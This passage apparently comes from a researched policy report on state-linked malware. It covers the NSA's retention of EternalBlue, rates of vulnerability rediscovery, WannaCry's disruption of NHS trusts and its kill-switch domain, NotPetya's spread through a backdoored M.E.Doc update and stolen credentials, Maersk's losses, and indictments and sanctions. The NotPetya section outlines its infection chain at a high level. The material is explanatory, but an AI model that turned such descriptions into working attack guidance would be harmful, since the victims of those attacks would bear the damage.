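EternalBlue shows another weakness in the 2014 process. The NSA was already using the exploit when the process began, so it did not clearly count as "newly discovered", and it is unclear whether other agencies considered it before the theft. A former official told the Washington Post that the government decided to warn software makers after August 2016 because the leaked exploits had lost much of their intelligence value. By then the choice was easy because the NSA could no longer rely on keeping the exploits to itself.

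Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said that the agency reported about 90% of the flaws it discovered to the companies concerned. Every flaw counts equally in that figure, so the remaining tenth could include the most useful exploits, which are often the most dangerous to lose because the software they attack is so common.

### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until shortly before WannaCry, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Foreign governments would keep their own exploits, and the NSA needs a way into the computers it spies on. Reporting a flaw may also protect users less than it seems to, because attackers can find another if the software has many, and some owners will not install the patch.

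Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft of EternalBlue to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he called for an international rule requiring governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. A stolen exploit is worse than a stolen missile in one way, because the thief can copy it without limit. According to an article in The Conversation, telling Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier would have given users much more time to update.

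Much of the dispute concerns rediscovery, when someone else independently finds a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. If that happens rarely, secrecy does the public little harm. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that, if rediscovery were rare enough, a review board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything.

Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. Over 90 days the figure was below 1%, and over all 14 years it was 40%. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half. If the annual risk stayed at 5.7%, an agency that kept a flaw for five years would face about a one-in-four chance that someone else would disclose it.

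*Taking Stock*, a Harvard study by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), found a higher rate of rediscovery. Different people had independently reported 12.7% of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, most of them in widely used software. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. The study's first version had given a range of 15% to 20% within a year, according to Naked Security, but Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates after finding that Google's testing software had created many of the apparent duplicates. They also dropped a thought experiment suggesting that rediscovery of flaws held by intelligence agencies might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws found in use each year.

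The two studies measured different groups. The Harvard data came from flaws reported to software makers, and many of the people looking for them examined the same popular programs. Ablon and Bogart think private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different methods, which would make them less likely to find the same flaws as public researchers. Neither study could count a flaw that a foreign intelligence agency had also found and kept secret, so both may miss the kind of rediscovery that worries the NSA most.

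EternalBlue reached criminals through theft, which a low rediscovery rate does not prevent. If thieves had a hypothetical 5% chance each year of obtaining an agency's stockpile, on top of the 5.7% annual risk of rediscovery, the chance of the agency losing control of a given flaw within five years would rise from about 25% to 42%. Theft can also expose the whole stockpile in a day, while rediscovery usually exposes one flaw at a time.

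The rediscovery estimates also predate the AI systems that now search for flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reported Google figures in which monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. More searching probably makes a flaw harder to keep secret, although the totals do not show how often two searchers found the same one. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the government must change how it retains flaws for offensive use.

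AI may also shorten the time available for patching. Google's researchers suggested that attackers were using AI to turn patches and public announcements into exploits. The US government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check reports of AI-discovered flaws and speed up repairs, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the government had promised too much but the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

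### Why English hospitals were still vulnerable

WannaCry reached England's National Health Service (NHS) on the morning of Friday 12 May. *Investigation* (2017, revised April 2018), by Britain's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found disruption at at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. Another 46 reported disruption without a recorded infection, often because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

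Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Others lost access to scanners, test results and patient records. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, but that count omitted repeat outpatient visits, so it estimated the total at 19,494. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. No NHS organisation reported physical harm to a patient, and the authorities said none paid the ransom.

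The National Audit Office found no official estimate of the cost. In October 2018 the health department put it at £92 million, made up of about £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer support and repairs. Researchers at Imperial College London later valued the hospital activity lost at infected trusts at £5.9 million. Their figure left out the repairs, but it suggests that the government may have overestimated the lost care.

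Obsolete software explains only a minority of the infections. About 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing regular patches. Some copies were built into MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update. But most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had told trusts to install it.

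Central government did not know whether NHS trusts had followed the security instructions they had been given. NHS Digital could not order a trust to fix a weakness, and its security inspections were voluntary. None of the 88 trusts it inspected before the outbreak had passed. It later concluded that the trusts following its advice were mostly those that already had fairly good security, while the vulnerable ones did little. It attributed their inaction to a poor understanding of the risk rather than to neglect.

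Large organisations had more to keep track of. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more people than the median trust, and some managers said that mergers had left them with incompatible systems and many versions of Windows. Official ratings of a trust's leadership had no clear relationship with infection, but inspectors had not assessed computer security.

The National Audit Office found that trusts could have protected themselves by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, whether or not they had patched their systems. Trusts could also have separated old equipment from the rest of the network, although staff might then have had to transfer some information by hand.

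On the day of the attack, NHS England began asking trusts to confirm that they had installed the patch. No one had required them to confirm this before. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches, with help from their technology suppliers. Some may have installed them before the attack, so the figure does not show how much the outbreak sped up patching.

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Washington Post that the disclosure process had worked because the NSA warned Microsoft in time. In his view, the mistake was that no senior official told the public how serious the flaw was. But NHS trusts had received two specific warnings, and many still had not installed Microsoft's patch.

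### The domain that stopped WannaCry

Before encrypting files or spreading, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a domain with a name of about forty random-looking characters, and shut down only if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the domain when the outbreak began, so every copy went ahead.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, found the domain name while examining the worm and registered it that Friday for about $10. He tracked botnets for a living and often pointed unused malware domains to a sinkhole. He did not know that registering it would act as a kill switch. New copies of WannaCry contacted his server, received an answer and stopped.

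The author's reason for including the check is unknown. It may have been a deliberate off switch, or a way to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests to any domain, even one that does not exist. If it was meant to detect test systems, registering the name would have made every connected computer look like one.

Defenders against Conficker had to block thousands of domain names and still could not remove the worm. Hutchins had to register only one because WannaCry's author had made its spread depend on a single domain that anyone could buy. Registering it did not unlock files already encrypted, and the worm still ran on computers that could not reach the internet directly. People using Mirai botnets flooded Hutchins's server with traffic, apparently to revive the outbreak, but the server stayed online. New versions with different domains appeared within days, and other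 researchers registered those too.

In August 2017 the FBI arrested Hutchins in Las Vegas over unrelated malware he had helped write as a teenager. The malware, Kronos, stole banking passwords. He pleaded guilty in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release.

### What the patch, the kill switch and luck contributed

The kill switch probably did the most to limit the damage on 12 May. Of the 34 trusts locked out of devices, 29 were in two NHS regions, the North and the Midlands and East. NHS England thinks this was partly because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the domain. From the following Monday until mid-September, officials identified 92 more organisations, including 21 trusts, whose systems contacted the domain. Some of these trusts may only have been checking the domain as part of their security work,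 but if all 21 were infected, the kill switch kept the number locked out at 34 instead of at least 55.

The kill switch worked so quickly because it reduced *K*, the number of new victims each copy finds per hour, to zero for every new copy that could reach the domain. This happened even on machines whose owners had done nothing.

The patch had protected some computers before the outbreak, but nobody knows how many WannaCry would otherwise have infected. It also fixed the underlying flaw, whereas a machine saved by the kill switch was still vulnerable to another worm that didn't check Hutchins's domain. NotPetya used EternalBlue the following month. NHS staff worked through the weekend after WannaCry to patch machines before offices reopened on Monday, and Microsoft took the unusual step of releasing a patch for Windows XP.

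The domain registration and the patch both depended partly on luck. WannaCry's author happened to use an unregistered domain, and Hutchins happened to register it within hours. The attack began on a Friday, when most family doctors were about to close for the weekend. The Shadow Brokers could also have published EternalBlue with their first tools in August 2016, seven months before the patch. Hutchins might still have stopped WannaCry, but computer owners would have had no patch to install before the next worm arrived.

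## NotPetya and harm beyond the authors' intent, 2017

On 27 June 2017, just over six weeks after WannaCry, another program that used EternalBlue began destroying data in Ukraine. It borrowed code from Petya, ransomware from the previous year, and became known as NotPetya once researchers realised its ransom demand was a disguise. ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, found that paying the ransom could not help, because the program generated keys containing characters that the ransom screen did not accept. The American and British governments later attributed the attack to the Russian military.

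### A false update for tax software

NotPetya's authors did not need to scan the internet for their first victims. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses paid their taxes with a program called M.E.Doc, according to Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study. The attack went as follows:

1. The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password at M.E.Doc's maker and broke into a server that nobody had updated for four years.
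2. They put a back door into M.E.Doc's updates, which installed themselves automatically, and used it to deliver NotPetya.
3. On each infected computer, NotPetya ran a version of Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords and other login credentials from a computer's memory.
4. It used those credentials, with ordinary Windows administration tools, to start copies of itself on other computers in the same network.
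5. It also tried EternalBlue, which worked on computers without Microsoft's March patch.

Automatic updates had shortened the patch gap for Windows, but here they delivered the malware.

Defenders had missed a warning. On 18 May, ESET noticed that ransomware called XData, found mostly in Ukraine, appeared on computers just after M.E.Doc ran. XData also spread with stolen credentials. Because it did not spread widely, ESET assumed that the attackers had tricked users with messages sent through M.E.Doc. If ESET had identified the real cause, M.E.Doc's maker would have had almost six weeks to secure its update server before NotPetya.

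### Why patched computers fell

Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue, but NotPetya could still spread to patched computers by logging in with a valid password. Suppose a firm has patched 99 of its 100 computers. NotPetya infects the unpatched one and finds the password of an administrator who logged in that morning. If that password works on every computer, the firm can lose all 100. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by Federal Reserve economists, describes the same route from unpatched machines to patched ones.

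Separating networks would have blocked some of these logins. A firm divides its computers into groups and allows only the connections between groups that its work requires. An accounting computer in Odessa then cannot log in to a computer at a port terminal in Rotterdam, even with the right password.

### Maersk

The Danish company Maersk operated nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. NotPetya entered its network through a copy of M.E.Doc in Odessa. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*, Adam Banks, Maersk's chief technology and information officer, says an administrator had logged on to the M.E.Doc server the day before the attack to take an inventory before the company moved it to the cloud. He says NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials first, and they gave access to the rest of the network.

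Banks said NotPetya infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. If it started from one machine and grew exponentially, the number of infections doubled about every 26 seconds. Maersk's staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, according to Steinberg and colleagues.

NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 servers at Maersk. Seventeen of the company's 76 port terminals stopped working, lorries queued outside, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power. Employees eventually took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

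Maersk had backups of most individual servers, but not of its domain controllers, the servers that determine which users may access which systems. It had set up its roughly 150 domain controllers to restore one another, which failed when NotPetya wiped all but one of them at once. The last one survived because a power cut had disconnected its office. Steinberg and colleagues place that office in Ghana and say that an employee carried the data to Nigeria, and a colleague took it from there to Britain. But Banks, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, and another Maersk executive, Andy Powell, quoted by Dark Reading, place the office in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks estimated that the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

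Maersk could take bookings from existing customers again after two days. It installed 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, its chairman said in IT Pro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three months according to Banks.

The cost is less certain. In August 2017 the company expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, mostly from lost revenue in July. By November it had raised the low end to $250 million, according to *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017). Infosecurity Magazine's report of Banks's 2025 talk gives $700 million, excluding lost revenue. That is more than twice the company's highest estimate, even though the company had described lost revenue as the largest part of its losses.

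Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) said that Windows and antivirus updates had not been "an effective protection". Banks also said that Maersk had installed the patch for EternalBlue. But Steinberg and colleagues report that some servers ran Windows 2000 and that Maersk's own technology executives had warned about patching and poor network separation. Maersk had budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because the executives' pay did not depend on it.

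Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines, less than 1% of the actual number, if Maersk had granted administrator privileges only for limited periods. The advertising group WPP provides some evidence that separating systems also limits damage. It lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute partly to its systems not being fully integrated. An advertising firm may also find it easier than a shipping line to work without computers. Within Maersk, six of the nine businesses, including all those in energy, kept operating normally.

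### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues attribute this figure to a White House assessment, but nobody seems to have published the calculation. In its public statement in February 2018, the White House cited only "billions of dollars in damage", according to Insurance Journal (2018).

Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses that eight listed companies reported:

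| Company | Business | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines and vaccines | $670 million |
| FedEx | Deliveries | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Transcription for hospitals | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

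These losses add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues used records of trading relationships to examine the companies' customers, whose profits fell when deliveries stopped. They estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion, with the damage concentrated among those that had few alternative suppliers. If that estimate is right, about 80% of the combined loss fell on customers, which could be harmed without being infected themselves.

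Another count, by Tom Johansmeyer for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, found about $4.9 billion in damage, including insurance losses and up to $560 million in Ukraine. It used much higher figures for Merck and FedEx. The Ukrainian figure is also weak. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer traced it to a Ukrainian finance minister's "boldest assumption" that the attack might cost 0.5% of GDP. He thinks Ukraine's true loss could have been as low as $200 million.

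Most of the infections seem to have been in Ukraine, though most of the financial loss was elsewhere. Microsoft detected NotPetya on more than 12,500 machines there before finding it in 64 other countries. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported a worldwide total below 20,000, with more than 70% in Ukraine. That total must be far too low, since Maersk alone lost 49,000 laptops. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) quotes ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage occurred in Ukraine. That estimate makes more sense as a share of infections than as a share of financial loss.

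NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state-controlled energy firms Rosneft and Gazprom, the bank Sberbank and the medical laboratory chain Invitro. According to Fortune (2017), Rosneft said the attack had not affected its oil production. Writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Johansmeyer estimated Russia's losses at roughly $245 million but acknowledged that a key assumption was arbitrary. He took the losses of Maersk and Merck as a share of revenue, applied that share to Rosneft and Sberbank, and kept a fifth of the result because their operations had continued.

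### Was the spread an accident?

ESET thought NotPetya's authors had underestimated how far it would spread. WannaCry used EternalBlue against random internet addresses, but NotPetya used it only within the local network. Its authors had therefore limited its reach, whether to avoid foreign victims or for some other reason. The limit failed because virtual private networks, which are encrypted links, connected companies abroad to branches or business partners in Ukraine. ESET (2018) later described the worldwide victims as "most probably" unintended.

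Steinberg and colleagues argue instead that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. The attackers must have expected some foreign victims, because such companies used M.E.Doc too. ESET's discovery of a possible predecessor, Moonraker Petya, also suggests that they could have built a worm that spread less widely. It had limited ability to spread and reached only a few organisations, according to Security Affairs. But the attackers are unlikely to have planned the whole outbreak, because some of the victims were Russian. They probably intended or accepted some harm abroad without knowing how large it would be.

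Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, also escaped its target but did far less harm. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The control computers there had no internet connection, so Stuxnet spread through USB drives and local networks until someone carried it inside. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

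Stuxnet interfered with machinery only if it found industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz, so most of its accidental victims suffered little damage. Its developers also limited each infected USB drive to three new computers and programmed the worm to stop spreading in June 2012. NotPetya was limited in where it could use EternalBlue, but it destroyed data wherever it spread.

Individuals, as well as governments, have misjudged how their malware would spread. Robert Morris made his 1988 worm check whether a computer already had a copy, but had it ignore the answer one time in seven, which was often enough to overload machines. ILOVEYOU's author said his worm had spread further than he expected.

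### When the sentence depends on the damage

These mistakes matter for deterrence because courts often scale sentences to the damage, as in the Melissa case. The argument against relying on such a threat has five steps:

1. The law makes the punishment increase with the damage.
2. An author decides whether to release a worm before anyone knows the damage, so only the damage he expects can deter him.
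3. Most worms do little damage, but a few do an enormous amount.
4. An author who has tested his worm on a few computers, or has seen similar worms fizzle out, expects an ordinary result.
5. He therefore fears the punishment for an ordinary worm, although most of the total damage comes from the rare disasters.

Suppose authors release 100 worms. Ninety-nine cause $1 million in damage each and one causes $10 billion. The average is about $101 million, and the single disaster accounts for 99% of the total. If courts caught every author and imposed one day in prison per $1 million in damage, the average sentence would be about 101 days, but an author who expected a typical result would expect a sentence of only one day.

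A worm's author may not learn the risk from experience, because if he has followed 20 earlier worms, there is an 82% chance that none of them was a disaster. Legal maximums weaken the threat of punishment further. Without one, the $10 billion worm's author would be sentenced to 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A ten-year maximum would reduce the average sentence to about 37 days.

The fourth step is the weakest. Malware authors hear mostly about the worms that became famous, so they may overestimate the damage instead. NotPetya's authors had also seen WannaCry use the same exploit to disrupt hospitals and companies only weeks earlier. They could not have predicted how much Maersk would lose, but they had good reason to expect that some victims might have very large losses.

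### Punishing recklessness or the release itself

Prosecutors do not have to prove that an author intended the damage to convict him. In 1991 an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had intended to enter computers without permission, even if he had not meant to harm them. Current US law generally allows up to ten years in prison for a first offender who intentionally causes serious damage to computers. If he intended only to break in, the maximum is usually five years if he was reckless about the damage and one year if he was not.

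Recklessness means ignoring a risk one knows about. In the example, an author who knew that one worm in a hundred caused a disaster could not defend himself by saying he had hoped for a better result. But an author who sincerely believed that his worm could not leave a test network might not be reckless. The rule makes it easier to convict an author after a disaster, though it does not necessarily make him think about one beforehand.

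A ban on release avoids the forecasting problem. If each of the 100 authors received 101 days for releasing a worm, the total prison time would be the same as under the scaled sentences, but every author would know the penalty in advance. The drawback, as Stigler argued, is that a uniform penalty gives an offender no reason to limit the harm. A legislature could address this by lengthening the sentence for choices the author controls, such as attacking random addresses or leaving out a stop date.

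Some malware authors have built in limits, such as CodeRedII's stop date and Conficker's keyboard check, which shows that they think about spread before release. But a limit can serve the author's own interests, such as keeping an operation secret or avoiding the police at home, and it works only if the author understands the networks the worm will reach. NotPetya would also stop on a computer that already had a file with a particular name in its Windows folder. Administrators had to create that file on each machine, so it helped far less than registering WannaCry's single domain had.

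The choice between these rules made little practical difference for NotPetya. US prosecutors later charged Russian officers over the attack, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. Expected damage could still have influenced the Russian government if it feared retaliation from other states.

### More selective wipers in Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 brought many more wipers, programs that destroy data, but none has caused a worldwide outbreak like NotPetya's. The day before the invasion, HermeticWiper struck hundreds of computers in Ukraine and a few in Latvia and Lithuania. In at least one organisation, the attackers installed it through the organisation's own system for managing Windows computers. A companion worm, HermeticWizard, searched only the local network for further victims. In 2025 attackers again used an organisation's own administration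 software to distribute a wiper called PathWiper.

Attacks without a worm could still cause harm abroad. On the morning of the invasion, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe by sending commands through the company Viasat's management network. A German manufacturer lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines. The damage crossed borders because customers in many countries shared one satellite service.

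The change probably has more to do with military needs than with criminal law. Someone who installs a wiper by hand can choose the victim and the moment, and is less likely to destroy a computer his own side is using to spy. A worm that crippled companies in NATO countries might also have widened the war. Defenders had also patched the flaw behind EternalBlue, moved government data to foreign cloud services and received help from security companies.

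Fear of hitting Russia again may have contributed, but Johansmeyer's estimate suggests that NotPetya cost Russian companies too little to change the government's strategy. Outside observers cannot tell these explanations apart, because an attacker who wants precision and one who fears retaliation would both avoid a worm.

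## Indictments and sanctions against state hackers, 2018 to 2026

US prosecutors have charged three North Korean and six Russian men with taking part in the conspiracies behind WannaCry and NotPetya. All nine allegedly worked for military intelligence, and none appears to have been arrested.

| Made public | Measure | Time since the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | The US attributes WannaCry to North Korea | 7 months |
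| February 2018 | The US and Britain attribute NotPetya to the Russian military | Almost 8 months |
| March 2018 | The US sanctions two Russian intelligence agencies, partly over NotPetya | Almost 9 months |
| September 2018 | The US charges and sanctions Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry | 16 months |
| July 2020 | The EU imposes sanctions over both worms | Just over 3 years |
| October 2020 | The US charges six Russian officers over NotPetya | Over 3 years |
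| February 2021 | The US charges two more North Koreans over WannaCry | Almost 4 years |

Public attribution is the simplest of these measures, because a government can blame another country without publishing its evidence. To bring criminal charges, however, prosecutors must persuade a judge or a grand jury that there is probable cause, and must be ready to prove the case at trial, as Hinck and Maurer (2020) explain in *Persistent Enforcement*. The defence takes no part in the probable-cause decision, so no court has tested the evidence against the nine men.

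### Park Jin Hyok and the reused accounts

Prosecutors in Los Angeles accused Park, a programmer, of working for more than ten years for Chosun Expo, which they called a front for the North Korean government. They also accused his group of attacking Sony Pictures in 2014 over a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, and of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The two charges against him carried a combined maximum of 25 years in prison.

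Investigators built the case by linking the attacks through email accounts, false names, code and servers that the group had reused, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Some of the group's internet addresses were in North Korea. WannaCry and two earlier versions of it resembled the group's other malware, and the group had spread them through the same infrastructure.

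This kind of evidence is better at identifying groups than individuals. Hinck and Maurer found that the complaint revealed much about North Korean methods but little about Park. North Korea called him a "non-entity" and denied that he existed. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges North Korean Hacker for WannaCry and Sony Cyber Attacks* (2018) reports that, according to a Justice Department official, the two governments had not discussed extradition.

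The 2021 indictment added Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il and accused all three men of trying to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion. North Korea had at times stationed them in China and Russia, where an arrest on American charges was unlikely. Prosecutors had more success with people and money outside those countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks* reports that Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who had laundered money for the group, agreed to plead guilty. The FBI also obtained warrants to seize about $1.9 million in cryptocurrency stolen from a New York company, roughly 16% of its loss.

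### Six officers of Unit 74455

The 2020 indictment named six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call the unit Sandworm. Prosecutors alleged that Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin each wrote parts of NotPetya. They accused Anatoliy Kovalev and Artem Ochichenko of working on other operations, such as sending deceptive emails to people involved in the 2018 Winter Olympics. Prosecutors also blamed the group for blackouts in Ukraine and for interference in France's 2017 election.

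The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts NotPetya's cost to three of its victims at nearly $1 billion. One of the three, the Pennsylvania health system Heritage Valley, couldn't use its surgery, radiology and heart care computers for about a week.

Comparing code is not enough to establish which officer wrote which component. Prosecutors thanked the governments or intelligence services of several countries, along with Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, but did not say in the announcement how they had learned each man's role. A few months earlier, Hinck and Maurer had called the absence of charges over NotPetya puzzling and suggested that the United States was protecting its intelligence sources.

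In 2022 the United States offered up to $10 million for information about the six. The offer had the same weakness as the reward for Bogachev, the operator of GameOver Zeus.

### What a sanction does

American sanctions freeze a person's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with him. EU sanctions also ban him from entering member states. The EU first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, against six people and three organisations, according to the EEAS's *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020). The EU listed Chosun Expo over WannaCry, and Unit 74455, whose hackers it linked to NotPetya, according to Alston & Bird's *EU announces first sanctions under EU cyber sanctions regime*. Britain was still applying EU sanctions at the time and has since adopted its own.

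Sanctions put more pressure on the people and companies that hackers depend on than on the hackers themselves. An officer who is paid in roubles and takes his holidays in Russia loses very little when he is sanctioned, but a cryptocurrency exchange that handles stolen money could lose its bank accounts and most of its customers.

A taskforce that RUSI, a British defence think tank, convened in September 2025 took the same view. It recommended paying more attention to exchanges, technology suppliers and other service providers. It said the EU acts slowly because all 27 members must agree to each listing, and governments are reluctant to share the intelligence that would convince the others. The EU had listed only 17 people and four organisations under its cyber regime, and the taskforce's experts had seen little evidence that the listings had disrupted anyone's finances.

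The EU and Britain have since moved faster. In July 2026 they announced their first joint sanctions package, with the EU sanctioning nine people and four organisations and Britain 24 people and organisations, according to Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia’s cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026).

### Orders, protection and immunity

A criminal can avoid the risk of prison by no longer attacking computers, but a state officer may be punished for refusing an order to attack. The threat of foreign prosecution or sanctions therefore deters him only if it outweighs the threat of punishment at home. His government also pays him, shields him from extradition and may reward him. Participants in the RUSI taskforce said that Russian officers had sometimes received praise at home after being sanctioned.

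Hinck and Maurer collected 24 American cases, unsealed between 2014 and early 2019, against 93 people whom they linked to foreign governments. Police had arrested 6% of them. Neither Karim Baratov nor Peter Romar, two of those arrested, was an intelligence officer. Baratov was a criminal in Canada who had helped Russian officers break into Yahoo accounts, and Romar, who was in Germany, belonged to a pro-government Syrian group.

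If prosecutors charged one state hacker in ten and police arrested 6% of those charged, a hacker's chance of arrest would be 0.6%. Even if every arrest led to 20 years in prison, the expected sentence would be about six weeks.

An officer who is caught may also claim immunity. Accredited diplomats generally cannot be prosecuted in the country where they serve. Other officials sometimes argue that only their state should answer for what they did on its behalf. Lawyers disagree about how far that argument protects someone who secretly damages computers abroad. It did not protect two French agents whom New Zealand convicted after the 1985 bombing of the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior, even though France had admitted ordering the attack. But France put pressure on New Zealand, and both agents were home within three years.

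Two cases from April 2018 show how much an arrest can depend on having charges ready. Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers who had come to The Hague to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They carried diplomatic passports and the United States had no charges ready, so the Dutch expelled them. American prosecutors charged them six months later, when they were out of reach. Also in April, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation secrets, on charges that American prosecutors had already filed under seal. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison but went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

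Prosecutors therefore have to choose. A secret charge may catch a suspect who travels, while a public one warns him to stay at home.

### What a public charge may still achieve

Having to stay in one's home country is itself a penalty, especially for a young programmer who might later want to work abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2019) argues that charges may discourage some hackers from working with particular governments. The effect could be strongest on freelancers and contractors, who are freer to refuse than officers are.

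Charges also expose hackers' methods. Defenders can search their networks for the accounts and code that prosecutors describe, and the hackers have to replace tools that have become public. Publishing names can reveal more than a government intended. After the American, British and Dutch governments named several GRU officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat found 305 possible colleagues in a list of car registrations.

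A charge can also support other measures. The US Treasury sanctioned Park and Chosun Expo on the day prosecutors unsealed the complaint. But officially blaming a state can hurt victims' insurance claims. The insurers of Merck and Mondelez refused to pay for NotPetya's damage, arguing that a Russian attack fell under the exclusion for acts of war. New Jersey courts rejected that argument in Merck's case, and both disputes ended in settlements. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks, so a government's attribution could help an insurer reject a claim.

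Finally, prosecutors can use a charge to state a norm by describing particular acts as crimes. The 2020 indictment, which describes what happened to a hospital in Pennsylvania, is more specific than the vague phrases about responsible behaviour that diplomats have agreed on. But the norm is less persuasive coming from a country whose own computer-crime law exempts its intelligence agencies. Hinck and Maurer report that former NSA hackers have worried that China or Russia might charge them in return. Russia had not done so when Hinck and Maurer wrote, but it had sanctioned American justice officials over the seizure of the card thief Roman Seleznev.

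### What the same groups did next

North Korea's hackers continued their attacks after prosecutors announced the charges against Park in September 2018. According to the 2021 indictment, they stole $6.1 million from a Pakistani bank through cash machines the next month, attacked a Maltese bank in February 2019, and were still distributing malicious cryptocurrency programs in September 2020. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, more than the 2021 indictment accused the three men of trying to steal in total. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week.

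Members of the RUSI taskforce still thought that sanctions and seizures had made it much harder for North Korea to turn stolen cryptocurrency into usable money. That is plausible, because the thieves need exchanges and other intermediaries, many of which fear American sanctions. But several participants were current or former officials judging their own governments' policy, and RUSI's paper doesn't estimate how much stolen cryptocurrency North Korea failed to convert. The thieves may also steal more to make up for what they can't keep.

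American prosecutors had already charged Kovalev, a member of Unit 74455, in July 2018 over interference in the 2016 US election. According to the 2020 indictment, the unit kept hacking after those charges. In 2019 it tried to break into the network of Georgia's parliament and defaced many Georgian websites.

The unit remained active after 2020. Ukrainian defenders stopped its attempt to cut off electricity in April 2022, but it helped cause a blackout that October. Ukraine also blamed it for an attack in December 2023 that disconnected about 24 million customers of the mobile operator Kyivstar. These operations are a poor test of whether indictments deter attacks, because a government willing to fight a war and accept sanctions on its whole economy was unlikely to change its plans over charges against six officers.

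Russian operations outside Ukraine are more informative. On 29 December 2025, attackers used a new wiper against more than 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant and a manufacturer in Poland. They failed to cut off the electricity supply, but half a million people could have lost power in midwinter, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Charging the unit accused over NotPetya had not deterred the Russian state from using another, since Britain and the EU attributed this attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, a separate intelligence agency.

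Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) concludes that Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine has not had the strategic effects Moscow expected. The attacks continued, so this finding supports defence rather than deterrence.

### Do indictments and sanctions change state behaviour?

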